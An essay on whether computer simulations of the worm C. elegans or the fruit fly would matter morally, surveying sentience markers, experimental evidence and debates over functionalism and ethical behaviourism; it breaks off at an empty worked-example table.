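# Whether a Simulated Worm or Fly Would Matter Morally, and What a Simulation Must Reproduce

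## The question and the terms it depends on

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a roundworm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. Researchers disagree about whether anything can go well or badly for such an animal. Suppose something can, so the worm has some moral significance. Would a computer simulation of the worm have any? An online discussion in 2026 raised roughly this question. The answer depends on two claims that are easy to confuse.

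One claim concerns the animal: the worm has welfare, meaning that its life goes well or badly for the worm itself. The other concerns the copy: whatever gives the worm its welfare is still present when a computer runs a model of the worm. Call these the animal link and the copy link. A simulated worm inherits welfare only if both hold, so for someone unsure of both, the chances multiply:

P(the copy inherits welfare) = P(the worm has welfare) × P(the copy keeps it, if the worm has it)

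Multiplying made-up figures of one in ten for the worm and one in five for the copy gives one in fifty. The figure for the copy also varies with the kind of copy.

Either link can fail while the other holds. If the worm has no feelings, a perfect copy of it would have none either. Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, comes close to this position on the worm. He calls a system a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of feeling that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore, and if that evidence is rich enough to design precautions around. Adult insects qualify, but he ranks nematodes lower, as an "investigation priority". Even a full emulation of *C. elegans* would therefore not be a candidate on current evidence. This is because of the evidence about nematodes, not because the emulation runs on a computer, since he thinks a neuron-by-neuron emulation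 of an insect should count as a candidate if it behaves as the insect does.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth instead challenges the copy link, disputing in a prize-winning essay that complex computation can give rise to consciousness. Gardels (2026) presents the essay to general readers in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*. If Seth is right, a fly could suffer while a perfect simulation of it felt nothing.

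### Two animals and their wiring

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and passes signals on. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) gives the textbook picture, in which a neuron adds up its inputs until they reach a threshold, then sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, down a fibre called the axon. When the spike reaches a synapse, a junction with another neuron, it causes a small change of voltage there. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which. Modellers write it as a grid of numbers in which the entry A<sub>ij</sub> counts the synapses from neuron j to neuron i, sometimes with a plus sign if the connection is excitatory or a minus sign if it is inhibitory.

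In the 1960s Sydney Brenner and his colleagues began studying the worm *C. elegans*, partly because it was small enough for them to trace every connection in its nervous system by hand under an electron microscope. *A Pipeline for Volume Electron Microscopy of the Caenorhabditis elegans Nervous System* gives its dimensions as about a millimetre by 70 micrometres. The species has two sexes, male and hermaphrodite, and the familiar count of 302 neurons is for the hermaphrodite. Twenty of these neurons serve the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, and 282 serve the rest of the body, according to *Hub connectivity, neuronal diversity, and gene expression in the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome*. The neurons' positions and connections are much the same from one worm to the next.

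Researchers now have maps of the worm's neural connections for both sexes, but after decades of work the functions of many of its neurons are still unknown (Emmons, 2024, *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions*).

The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* is a much bigger undertaking. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) reports the FlyWire project's reconstruction of one adult female's brain. The reconstruction contains 139,255 neurons, about 460 times as many as the worm has, and 54.5 million synapses, compared with roughly ten thousand in the worm. A fly uses this brain to see, smell, hear, walk, fly, navigate over distances, interact with other flies and form long-term memories. Software first traced the neurons in microscope images, and people then spent about 33 person-years correcting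 the tracing, according to Mineault. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) has since described a map of a male's whole central nervous system. That map includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, so modellers can use it to connect the brain to a simulated body.

The question is practical because these nervous systems are small. A human brain has close to 100 billion neurons, and nobody has mapped one in the detail available for the worm and the fly. People are already running models built on the worm and fly maps. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems claimed that its emulated fly brain was controlling a virtual body, according to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* added the caveats that the brain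 model came from research published in 2024 and that Eon had not released the new part, the connection to the body.

By September hobbyists were posting videos of the male fly's connectome playing video games, and at least one Reddit user worried that people were torturing it. Mineault replied that virtual fly brains are not conscious, and added that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. He is probably right about those demonstrations, but they are weak evidence about whether a more faithful simulation would be conscious.

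### Experience, welfare and moral status

Consciousness, in the sense that matters here, is having any subjective experience at all. Birch gives the example of a child chasing a ball. It feels like something to be the child, but not to be the ball. He concedes that the usual phrase, "what it's like", points to experience more than it defines it, but richer definitions build in assumptions that much of the field rejects. Much of what a brain does involves no experience. For example, people don't feel the tiny corrections of grip that keep a cup from slipping. A nervous system might therefore guide an animal skilfully without any experience.

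Valence is the goodness or badness of an experience for the one who has it, and sentience is the capacity for experiences with valence. Some writers use "sentience" for consciousness in general, but this narrower usage, which is Birch's, is the common one in animal-welfare research. Valence covers more than pain. Human pain combines a sensation in part of the body with a feeling of badness, and Birch suggests that other animals might have the badness with little or none of the bodily sensation. So if a worm feels anything when it recoils from heat, "pain" may be the wrong word for it.

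Welfare needs a similar qualification. A plant can wither and a machine can degrade, and in a loose sense both are then doing badly, but neither has a welfare *for itself*, as Levy (2024) puts it in *Consciousness Ain't All That*. The loose sense can mislead us about simulations. Any programmer can write a worm with a variable named "energy" that runs down when the worm finds no food, but this doesn't establish that the decline is bad for anyone.

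A being has moral status if it matters in moral decisions for its own sake. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers distinguishes full status, which ordinary humans have, from partial status, which anything has if it matters for its own sake to some extent. A worm or its simulated copy would need only partial status to matter morally.

Philosophers disagree about what confers moral status, and the answer affects what a simulation must preserve. One tradition, from Jeremy Bentham to Peter Singer, ties moral status to valenced experience, meaning experience that feels good or bad, because a being that can neither suffer nor enjoy has no interests to protect. On this view, a simulated worm whose experiences were all neutral would not matter morally.

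Chalmers thinks this is too narrow. He imagines "philosophical Vulcans", beings who perceive, think and pursue projects such as advancing science but never feel pleasure or pain. He says killing one to save an hour's drive would be monstrous. For people who do not share this intuition, he offers an argument about humans whose feelings are real but very faint. If they matter as much as anyone else, it would be odd for the last small step to no feeling to remove all moral status. If they matter less, then actual people with muted emotions matter less too, which Chalmers regards as obviously false. He is inclined to conclude that consciousness of any kind is what gives a being moral status.

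Chalmers is less confident about simpler minds. The philosopher Declan Smithies asked him about a blob on the ocean floor that has occasional experiences of brightness and nothing else. Smithies holds that the blob has no interests and no moral status. Chalmers is "somewhat inclined" to grant it partial status, but says he is unsure. A conscious worm would surely be closer to the blob than to the Vulcan, so the Vulcan case supports the worm's moral status less than it first seems to.

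The dispute may not matter much in practice for living animals. Chalmers thinks affect, the pleasant or unpleasant side of experience, is among the oldest kinds of consciousness in evolution, so an insect that is conscious at all very plausibly feels pain. This evolutionary argument doesn't apply to a simulated copy, which might reproduce the machinery of perception but leave out whatever makes experience pleasant or unpleasant.

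Levy departs further from the tradition, arguing that much of moral status may rest on a system's functional properties, meaning what its states do, whether or not they feel like anything. His main example is access consciousness, which information has when it is available to many of a system's processes at once. Other philosophers have tied the special standing of persons to the privacy of experience or to having a point of view. Levy answers that access consciousness provides both. For example, a thought about giraffes that is available only within one person's mind is private even if no feeling accompanies it. He adds that a being with no experience could still have its desires satisfied, which on one standard theory is what it means for a life to go well.

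Levy claims that experience may not be necessary for moral value, though he allows that it may be sufficient. The usual objection is a thought experiment he takes from Uriah Kriegel, in which God offers you every success you could want on condition that you never experience anything again. Kriegel thinks such a life would be worth nothing to the person living it. Levy replies that a Homeric Greek, for whom glory was the highest good, might have accepted gladly, and that the intuition may reflect its period rather than reveal what has value. This is a fair reason to be cautious about the intuition, but it doesn't settle whether the Greek would have been right to accept. Chalmers also does not rule out that beings without experience matter morally. If he had to sacrifice either one conscious chicken or a planet of humanlike beings with no experience, he would in practice sacrifice the chicken,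 because he is not certain enough that the humanlike beings have no moral value.

For the worm, Levy's view makes the copy link easier to establish, because a program with the right organisation has the relevant functional properties and nobody needs to show that it feels. But the view may make the animal link harder to establish. Having desires, and sharing information widely across a mind, requires more than feeling brief, faint discomfort, and it is not obvious that 302 neurons are enough.

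### Three copies of a worm

A simulation is a computation that models how a system's states change, at a chosen level of detail called the grain. The grain can be as coarse as the animal's whole behaviour or as fine as its molecules. Three simulated worms illustrate this range.

The *behavioural copy* is an artificial neural network that engineers train on records of real worms' behaviour until its output matches that behaviour. Its internal workings need not resemble a worm's. DeepMind researchers built something similar for the fly in 2025. According to Futurism, they used reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, to move a simulated body, and did not derive the controller's activity from a connectome.

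The *connectome copy* has one model neuron for each real one, with connections taken from the map. Modellers usually give each neuron a very simple rule: it adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away over time, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. Mineault explains that the map gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not their strength or delay, or the electrical properties of the cells. Birch adds that it leaves out how experience changes the strengths. The modeller has to guess these values, borrow them from other experiments or fit them.

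The *molecular copy* adds the chemistry inside and between the cells, and the body that the nervous system controls. When *C. elegans* steers towards a smell, some of the processing happens within a single neuron. One stretch of its axon tracks the position of the head as it sweeps from side to side, another tracks the intensity of the smell, and the cell combines the two. A connectome copy that treats each neuron as a single point cannot represent this. *What it's like to be a worm*, an online essay, argues that 302 neurons make a simple system only if the processes inside them have little effect on how it works. Nobody has built a molecular copy. OpenWorm, a project that set out in 2011 to emulate the worm neuron by neuron, is still unfinished.

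An emulation is a simulation that produces a system's behaviour by reproducing its internal dynamics, as software on a PC can reproduce the workings of an old games console. The behavioural copy is a simulation of the worm but not an emulation. The connectome copy is an attempt to emulate the worm at the level of neurons, and it may fail even at that level if too much depends on what happens inside them.

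Realisation means actually having a property, as opposed to modelling it. A simulated pocket calculator does add, but a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet. Much of the dispute about the copy link, including Seth's part in it, is over whether feeling is more like addition or wetness.

Functionalism is the view that mental states are determined by the causal roles of a system's states, meaning what causes them and what they cause, and not by the system's substrate, the physical material and processes that make it up. Computational functionalism is the stronger view that carrying out the right computations is sufficient for consciousness, so a computer running them would be conscious. A functionalist who rejects this stronger view might hold that the relevant roles include keeping a body alive. A program's simulated metabolism keeps nothing alive, so even the molecular copy of the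 worm could fail to be conscious. This position is close to biological naturalism, which Seth uses to mean the view that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them.

Computational functionalists still have to say which computations matter for sentience, and at what level of detail. Birch accepts that sentience might depend on events at a finer scale than one needs to copy to recreate an animal's behaviour. He would take precautions before this is settled, because he thinks there is a realistic possibility that copying enough to recreate the behaviour would also recreate the sentience.

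## Signs of feeling in living worms and flies

A worm can't report what it feels, so researchers look for indirect evidence. Many use the marker method: they list behaviours and features of the nervous system that make feeling more likely, then check each species against the list. Brown and Birch (2025) explain in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?* that no marker is conclusive alone, but if species with some markers also tend to have others, the pattern may point to a real underlying capacity. Researchers can revise the list as they learn what produces each marker.

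Put in terms of probability, a marker changes the odds that an animal feels:

odds after finding the marker = odds before × P(marker | the animal feels) / P(marker | it does not)

If unfeeling animals would show the marker just as often as feeling ones, the ratio is one and the marker is worthless as evidence.

Birch and colleagues set out an influential list of eight markers of pain in a 2021 review of octopuses, crabs and their relatives for the British government. The markers are nociceptors (sensory cells that detect harmful stimuli), brain regions that integrate information, connections between the two, responses that painkillers alter, trade-offs between harm and reward, flexible protection of injuries, associative learning, and signs that an injured animal values painkillers. High confidence that an animal has three of them counts as "substantial evidence" of sentience, and high confidence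 in five counts as strong evidence.

### Heat, morphine and learning in the worm

*C. elegans* has nociceptors for heat, strong pressure and harmful chemicals. In *Thermal avoidance in Caenorhabditis elegans*, Wittenburg and Baumeister (1999) heated worms with a laser and saw an escape response in 98% of adults, which they describe as a reflex. This reflex would be a good sign that a heated worm was in pain if we already knew that worms could feel pain. It is much weaker evidence that worms can feel pain at all, because such a reflex could work just as well without any feeling.

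Morphine dulls pain in people, and it also slows the response to heat in at least one worm. The experiment often cited for nematodes used *Ascaris suum*, a parasitic roundworm, not *C. elegans*. The experimenters adapted a tail-flick meter, a device for testing painkillers on rodents, and timed how long the worms took to respond to heat. Higher doses of morphine produced longer delays, and naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, reversed the effect. A second blocker did not reverse it and even delayed the response on its own, so the drugs don't act on this worm quite as one would expect from mammals. A slower response also doesn't show that the worm feels less pain. Even in rodents, the tail flick is largely a spinal reflex, and morphine can slow it by acting on the spinal cord.

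*C. elegans* does respond to opioids in other ways. In *An opioid-like system regulating feeding behavior in C. elegans*, Cheong, Artyukhin and colleagues (2015) found that morphine made the feeding organ of starved worms pump faster, while naloxone slowed it. Mutants without one receptor showed neither effect. The doses were high, but the worm's outer layer lets drugs in poorly and its cells pump foreign chemicals out.

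A learning experiment bears more directly on valence. In *Caenorhabditis Elegans Exhibits Morphine Addiction-like Behavior via the Opioid-like Receptor NPR-17*, Ide, Kunitomo and colleagues (2022) found that worms came to prefer a chemical cue paired with morphine, more so at higher doses. Naloxone given alongside the morphine prevented this. The worms also showed aversion to withdrawal brought on by naloxone. They therefore behaved as if morphine was good for them and withdrawal was bad. But Brown and Birch include habits learned from an unconscious reward signal among the mechanisms that could produce such preferences, so the worms may not have felt any reward.

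Worms can learn, though researchers once assumed they were too simple to. They get used to gentle touch, learn to avoid bacteria that have made them ill, and form long-term memories. But they have failed at least one important test, trace conditioning, according to Becerra, Calixto and Orio (2023) in *The Conscious Nematode*. In trace conditioning, an animal must link a signal to an outcome that arrives only after the signal has stopped, so something in the animal has to persist between the two.

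### Crossing a barrier for food

Trade-offs became a marker of feeling largely through the work of the physiologist Michel Cabanac. He and his colleagues made thirsty rats walk through a cold tunnel to reach a sweetened drink. The rats drank more when the tunnel was warmer or the drink was sweeter, and the amount varied smoothly enough that the researchers could predict how much a rat would drink at combinations they had not tried. Cabanac proposed that the cold felt bad, the sweetness felt good, and the rat kept drinking as long as the experience was good on balance. Pleasure and displeasure would then provide a single scale for comparing very different things.

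Worms do something that looks similar. Experimenters place a harmful barrier, made of copper ions or concentrated fructose, between a worm and a source of diacetyl, an odour that usually signals food. Worms are more likely to cross when the odour is stronger and less likely when the barrier is more concentrated. Ghosh and colleagues reported in 2016 that worms are also more likely to cross when they have not eaten for a few hours.

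Because researchers have mapped the worm's neurons, they can say in some detail how this happens. In the account that Brown and Birch give, one pair of sensory neurons, AWA, detects the diacetyl and another, ASH, detects the fructose. Cells further along receive both signals, and the worm goes forward or turns back according to a weighted sum. In simplified form:

tendency to go forward = *a* × (strength of odour) − *b* × (strength of barrier)

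In a well-fed worm, a feedback loop boosts the signal from ASH, which raises *b*. Hunger suppresses the loop, which lowers *b*, and other signals can make the odour-detecting cells more sensitive, which raises *a*. Some decisions of this type need only three neurons, two that sense and one that receives signals from both. The worm's response to octanol, a repellent, needs only five neurons. Similar circuits in the human spinal cord and retina operate without awareness.

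Brown and Birch also point out that diacetyl, which is not food, attracts the worm directly. There is no sign that the worm represents the food that usually accompanies the odour, or represents itself as hungry; hunger changes the weights the circuit uses when it sums its inputs.

They contrast this with bumblebees. In a 2022 experiment, bees could visit a heated feeder with sweeter sugar water or an unheated one with weaker. Most accepted the heat when the difference in sweetness was large. The bees chose before landing, so they must have used what they had learned about each feeder rather than the heat and sugar themselves. A follow-up with empty feeders gave the same pattern, though with only ten bees. If a bee compares remembered rewards and harms at different places, it is doing more than reacting to two competing stimuli in front of it.

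Even so, feeling may not help an animal make good trade-offs. Brown has argued elsewhere that pain often interferes with them. Someone who has just stubbed a toe will struggle to weigh the pain calmly against being late for an appointment, and experiments show that pain disrupts people's performance on demanding tasks. Valenced experience might still drive an older and faster kind of decision, in which the animal acts on its strongest feeling. Cabanac's common currency is therefore only one possibility among several, and the rats' smooth trade-offs are weaker evidence for it than they first appear.

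### Six criteria for a conscious worm

Becerra and colleagues collect criteria from several theories of consciousness and ask whether *C. elegans* meets them. They conclude that it meets two and may meet another two, and they list two as unknown.

| Criterion | Found in the worm? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct global states | Yes | In sleep, about three quarters of the neurons active during waking fall silent; some anaesthetics change behaviour |
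| Binding and integration | Yes | The nervous system combines chemical, mechanical and temperature signals, sometimes in a single neuron |
| Flexible evaluation | Perhaps | Fifteen minutes or more in salt without food turns attraction to salt into repulsion |
| Embodiment and self | Perhaps | Copies of movement commands help distinguish changes the worm causes from changes in its surroundings; worms respond to each other's pheromones |
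| Intentionality (states that are about something) | Unknown | Neural maps of objects or of the worm's own body seem limited |
| Selective attention | Unknown | None listed |

The two criteria that worms clearly meet, sleep and the integration of signals, concern consciousness in general and have little to do with valence. Both could occur in an animal for which nothing was good or bad. The third criterion matters most for welfare, and the evidence for it is mixed. The repulsion from salt wears off in under five minutes. Becerra and colleagues find no evidence of emotional reactions or lasting changes in the value of a stimulus, and nobody has shown that worms can fully reverse a learned association over the long term.

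The evidence for a sense of self is even weaker. Pheromones affect how many worms enter a dormant state when dangerous bacteria are present, and the review treats this as a sign that a worm recognises its community. But dead worms contribute to this effect too, probably because their pheromones linger. That looks more like a response to a chemical concentration than recognition of other animals.

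Becerra and colleagues argue that many existing tests for consciousness may be too demanding, though they do not conclude that worms are conscious. Trace conditioning, for example, is one of a group of abilities called unlimited associative learning, which also includes learning a compound of sights and smells as one stimulus and building new associations on old ones. Proponents of unlimited associative learning say that an animal capable of it is probably conscious, but that lacking it doesn't rule consciousness out. Becerra and colleagues also suggest repeating the failed tests using stimuli that matter more to worms in nature, such as disease-causing bacteria. If worms then passed, the case that they are conscious would be considerably stronger.

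### Threats, injuries and navigation in the fly

The case for adult flies is stronger, partly because their behavior is more varied. Gibson and colleagues (2015) repeatedly passed a shadow over fruit flies in an enclosed arena. The flies ran and hopped more as the number of shadows increased, and they remained agitated after the shadows stopped. Shadows also drove hungry flies off their food, and the flies took longer to return after more shadows. Because this response builds up and persists, it resembles fear more than a reflex does.

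The persistence of a fly's response to shadows is not decisive evidence of feeling, because a simple internal quantity that rises with each shadow and then slowly falls would produce much the same pattern. The worm *C. elegans* similarly speeds up and ignores food for a period after an electric shock, and the experimenters compared this state to fear. If persistence counts as a sign of feeling in the fly, it should also count to some degree in the worm.

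Khuong and colleagues (2019) removed a leg from each fly and let the wound heal. Afterwards the flies tried to escape from temperatures that uninjured flies tolerate, an effect that lasted for weeks. The hypersensitivity arose partly because the central nervous system had lost some of its normal inhibition. In people, similar changes can cause chronic pain after nerve damage. The similarity is good evidence that flies and people share some of the mechanisms that regulate responses to harm. It is less clear whether flies also feel the unpleasantness of pain, since the central nervous system can amplify signals that never become conscious.

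Gibbons and colleagues (2022) applied the eight-marker list to insects. Adult flies and mosquitoes, which they scored together as one order, met six of the eight criteria, enough for "strong evidence" of pain. Becerra and colleagues (2023) still said that insects showed no evidence of pain so far, and treated recent results to the contrary as tentative. The score is also a rough summary, since several of the markers concern parts of the same pathway from harm to response and are therefore not independent pieces of evidence.

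A different argument for insects starts from consciousness rather than pain. In 2016, the neuroscientist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein proposed that an insect's brain builds an integrated model of the animal moving through its surroundings, much as the vertebrate midbrain does, and that such a model is enough for subjective experience. In one experiment they relied on, a fly held in place walked on a floating ball through a virtual scene while part of its brain, the central complex, tracked its heading. Barron and Klein think the worm has no similar model, because a hungry worm moves about more, but roughly at random, instead of heading for a remembered place.

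Their argument is controversial even for vertebrates, since some neuroscientists think experience requires a cortex. But it identifies a difference between worms and flies, and opinion has moved towards accepting that insects may be conscious. *Phenomenal interface theory* notes that the recent New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness recognises a realistic possibility of consciousness in insects.

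The fly's stage of life may matter too. A fruit fly larva, like a worm, searches for food by wandering randomly, as Becerra and colleagues point out. If consciousness requires the ability to find a remembered place, a larva might lack consciousness and acquire it as an adult. If it doesn't, the worm's wandering is a weaker reason to doubt that worms are conscious.

### If worms pass, are the tests any good?

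The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine took *C. elegans* to be too simple for consciousness, even though it has nociceptors, learns by association and makes trade-offs. She therefore argued in 2020 that passing these tests for consciousness is not good evidence of it in other animals either.

Even if worms feel nothing, the markers they show can still be evidence of feeling in other species, though weaker evidence than we had thought. Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten feeling species show a certain marker, and we had believed that two in ten unfeeling species do. Feeling species would then be 4.5 times as likely to show the marker, so finding it would raise a 10% chance of feeling to 33%. If evidence from worms led us to raise the second figure to four in ten, the ratio would fall to 2.25, and finding the marker would raise the chance only to 20%.

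The philosopher Kristin Andrews objects that Irvine rejects the markers by assuming that worms feel nothing, which is part of what the markers were supposed to help us find out. Andrews instead applies the eight-marker list to worms as others have applied it to crabs. She leaves trade-offs aside as doubtful and finds ample support for four other markers: nociceptors, integrative brain regions, responses to painkillers and associative learning. By the list's standard, that is "substantial evidence" of sentience. Her support for the painkiller marker includes the *Ascaris* experiment, which was on another species, but the other three markers would be enough to meet that standard.

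Andrews does not take this as a reason to trust the list. According to Faunalytics' *What If We Assumed That All Animals Are Conscious?*, she thinks the marker method mainly reinforces the belief that animals people already considered worth investigating are conscious. She proposes that researchers start by assuming all animals are conscious and develop a theory from there. This avoids assuming that worms feel nothing and may be a productive way to do science, but it doesn't settle whether worms feel, because it assumes they do.

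Brown and Birch still treat trade-offs as a marker of feeling, and they don't rule out feeling in worms. They would give a trade-off more weight as evidence when the animal represents things in the world, draws on memory or several senses, or when harm affects its attention. They judge that trade-offs in rats, iguanas, fishes, hermit crabs and bees have some of these features, and that those in nematodes have none. They add that the worm may be less simple than this suggests, since it may be capable of some spatial learning.

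This response is better than the other two because it doesn't require us to settle the worm's status first. But it depends on a link between feeling and representation that Becerra and colleagues question. They suggest that hunger or pain might be a raw feeling that comes before any representation of the world. If so, the simplicity of the worm's circuit shows that its trade-offs are poor evidence of feeling, but it isn't strong evidence that the worm feels nothing.

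Birch's ranking of nematodes below adult insects reflects this uncertainty. He groups them with insect larvae, spiders, and slugs and snails as investigation priorities. The evidence for feeling in these animals falls short of what he requires for candidacy, but more research could plausibly change that, and human activity affects them in ways that might call for precautions. He has not judged them to be unfeeling. The nematode's small brain is not the reason for its lower rank, since Birch warns against using brain size as a guide to sentience. The first link in the argument is therefore reasonably strong for an adult fly and weak, though not negligible, for a worm.

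### Knowing that an animal feels and knowing how

Even if the evidence removed all doubt that flies feel pain, a modeller would still not know which part of the fly to reproduce. Markers can be good evidence of pain without showing what produces it. *Phenomenal interface theory* makes this criticism of evidence gathered without a theory, arguing that even if we conclude that insects are probably conscious, we can still ask how and why they are.

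Explaining an animal's behaviour doesn't settle whether it feels anything. The worm is the clearest case, because researchers can explain much of what it does by its cells, their connections and the chemicals that modify them. *Quining qualia again. Ten reasons* observes that nothing in those explanations requires a felt quality of saltiness or heat. The paper also warns against inferring that the worm has no experience. The explanations would be the same if some of the mechanisms in them were also responsible for feeling, and we couldn't tell from them which ones were.

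Comparing conscious and unconscious processing directly could help. In *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, Birch (2020) starts from the hypothesis that consciously perceiving a stimulus makes it easier to apply a cluster of mental abilities to it. Researchers can test this in people by masking, which means showing a second image so soon after the first that the viewer's brain processes the first without the viewer seeing it. Birch wants a systematic search for the same cluster in invertebrates, including tests of whether masking disrupts it. If the search succeeded, it would narrow down which processing matters. But masking was developed mostly for vision, and Brown and Birch acknowledge that there is no reliable way yet to separate conscious from unconscious versions of states like pain. Some researchers doubt that the unconscious versions exist.

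Brown and Birch list seven mechanisms that could produce a trade-off, four that involve feeling and three that don't. Two of them are almost identical in structure. In both, a training signal has taught the animal to choose as it does, but in only one did the animal feel that signal as pleasure or pain. The bee approaching a heated feeder might be using either. A modeller who copied the bee's preferences, and even the rule by which it acquired them, would not know which mechanism the copy had.

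## Whether reproducing an animal's behaviour is enough

The philosopher John Danaher argues in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* that if a robot behaves in roughly the same way as an animal that matters morally, we should give it the same moral status, whatever is going on inside it. On this view, which he calls ethical behaviourism, a modeller's uncertainty about whether a copy feels anything should not change how we treat it.

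### Treating like behaviour alike

Danaher argues that we have to infer other beings' pain from their behaviour, because we can't observe it directly. When a dog yelps and pulls away from something, we infer that it is in pain. Brain scans also depend on this kind of inference, because neuroscientists learned which brain activity goes with pleasure by asking people in scanners how they felt. So behaviour is our main evidence for whatever gives a being moral status, and with dogs we already treat it as enough. Danaher concludes that if a robot shows roughly the behaviour that convinces us we have duties to a dog, consistency requires us to accept either that we have similar duties to the robot or that we were wrong to rely on that behaviour in the dog.

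The match doesn't have to be exact, because it would be odd to deny a robot moral status for never scratching its nose. But it does have to be consistent. If a friend limped into your office complaining of a sore leg, and the next day you saw them sprinting down the street, you would conclude from this further behaviour that they had been faking. Danaher thinks we should catch a robot that fakes pain in the same way.

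Danaher's claim is about evidence for moral status, not about what moral status consists in. It does not require the view, once held by philosophers such as Gilbert Ryle, that having a mental state is nothing more than being disposed to behave in certain ways. Danaher can accept that a dog matters because it is sentient. But if sentience is what matters, a robot could pass every behavioural test and still feel nothing, and someone who had followed his advice would have been reasonable but mistaken. He accepts that we should treat philosophical zombies, imaginary beings who act like people but have no experience, as people. When a reviewer asked about a *confirmed* zombie, he replied that no evidence that a being was a zombie could be strong enough to outweigh its behaviour.

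Danaher argues that what a being is made of doesn't matter. He imagines you learning that your spouse of twenty years is an alien with a silicon-based biology. It would be cruel to decide that your spouse no longer mattered. The example is persuasive, but perhaps partly because we assume that nobody built the alien to seem loving.

*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) makes a related argument about an AI whose performance matches a conscious being's on every empirical measure. If we attribute consciousness to the being because of its performance, we can't consistently withhold it from the AI. The paper concedes that someone who thinks consciousness requires particular biological properties may find a different explanation of the performance just as good. This is a large concession, because such a person isn't relying on performance alone.

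In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a computer that matches a frog in its behaviour and in the broad features of its cognition, such as having a long-term memory. If the frog were conscious and the computer were not, consciousness would make no difference to any of the psychological capacities we normally associate with it. Schwitzgebel doesn't rule this out, but he thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who believes it. Because his computer matches more than the frog's outward behaviour, the argument gives less support for thinking that a copy would be conscious if it worked nothing like a frog.

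Ethical behaviourism is also less useful for a worm than for a dog. Danaher's principle grants moral status to something only if it behaves like a being that people widely agree has that status. There is no such agreement about worms, and his examples of animals with small behavioural repertoires are chickens and mice.

The philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel rely even less on hidden properties. They object that we often cannot tell whether a being has the properties said to matter, and that people have used their choice of properties to exclude women and slaves. On their relational view, moral status depends on how we encounter another being and respond to it. They borrow the idea of another being "taking on a face" from the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas. Naming an animal or letting it live in the house can help it take on a face.

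Köhler (2023), in *Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?*, illustrates the response with an experiment in which children aged nine to fifteen talked and played with a robot called Robovie for about 15 minutes. An adult then ordered the robot into a closet, and it protested that the closet was dark and lonely. Köhler expects most people who watch the videos to feel for Robovie. But a person in another room was controlling it, and Köhler thinks we withdraw our moral concern once we learn this. If so, our responses depend partly on whether we believe something has a mind, and the relational view cannot avoid the question of whether it has one.

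The view also has the odd consequence that a virtual fly that people name and watch every day could have a better claim to moral status than the flies in their kitchens. A relationist might accept this, but doing so would not help anyone find out whether the virtual fly can suffer.

### A machine that looks everything up

In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could hold an hour's conversation as well as a person. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of that length. At each turn, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins the same way as the current one and types its next line. Block thought the machine had no intelligence of its own, though nobody could tell this from its answers.

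Köhler uses a version that covers a whole life. A person can tell apart only a finite number of inputs, so in principle a chip could store a suitable response to every sequence of inputs the person might receive. A body the chip controlled would behave much as the person does. But if a boulder were about to crush one of them, Köhler thinks you clearly should save the person.

Nobody could build such a machine, even for a worm. Suppose a worm can distinguish ten situations each second. One minute then allows 10<sup>60</sup> histories, and the table needs an entry for each, but the Earth contains only about 10<sup>50</sup> atoms.

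Block's lookup-table machine is a stronger objection to Ryle's view than to Danaher's. It is a counterexample to the claim that behaviour *constitutes* having a mind, even if the table is too large ever to exist. But Danaher's claim is about evidence, so it matters whether such a table could be built. If it couldn't, a real machine that behaves like a person for years must be using a more compact method, and perhaps that involves having a mind.

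Danaher could also reply that the lookup machine is not equivalent to a person, because he counts every pattern that people can observe from outside as behaviour, including brain activity, and the machine has nothing like that activity. Köhler points out that this reply makes ethical behaviourism give moral status to exactly the systems that a functionalist would say have minds. He argues that this is not a coincidence. Suppose everyone on Earth had a phone and a list of instructions about whom to call, and together they reproduced the activity of a brain, with one person for each neuron. (There aren't enough people for a human brain, but a worm's nervous system would need only 302.) People who think the network has no mind will also say that it has no moral status. If a functionalist persuades them that it has a mind, they will probably decide that it has moral status too.

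Some philosophers hold that a being has mental states only if its internal states have the right evolutionary history. On that theory, an android built in a factory has no mind, however it behaves. Köhler concludes that ethical behaviourism is plausible only if we first reject theories of this kind, so it doesn't let us avoid the dispute about minds. The broad definition of behaviour also fits badly with Danaher's claim in *What Matters for Moral Status* that evidence from brain activity is not particularly reliable. He can't easily use such evidence to exclude the lookup machine and then discount it elsewhere.

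### A worm's search in a few lines of code

Although a lookup table for everything a worm does is impossible, a table for a single behaviour can be tiny. *C. elegans* finds food partly by chemotaxis, movement guided by the concentration of a chemical. In 1999, Pierce-Shimomura, Morse and Lockery tracked single worms as they approached two attractive chemicals. The worms alternated between fairly smooth runs and bouts of sharp turns, which the researchers called pirouettes. Pirouettes were most likely to begin when the concentration was falling and least likely when it was rising. The researchers then built this relation into a simulation of a single moving point, which climbed both the original gradient and one with a new shape.

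A simplified version fits on a line. The simulated worm moves one step each second, and the concentration rises by one unit for each step to the right. After each step, the worm reverses direction with probability

P(turn) = 0.1 × 2<sup>−ΔC</sup>

where ΔC is the change in concentration over that step. The values are illustrative. When the worm is climbing, ΔC is +1 and the chance of turning is 0.05. When it is descending, ΔC is −1 and the chance is 0.20. The program draws a number between 0 and 1 and turns the worm if the number is below the chance. Here are eight steps from a concentration of 10, with the worm heading down at first:

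| Step | Heading | New concentration | Chance of turning | Number drawn | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
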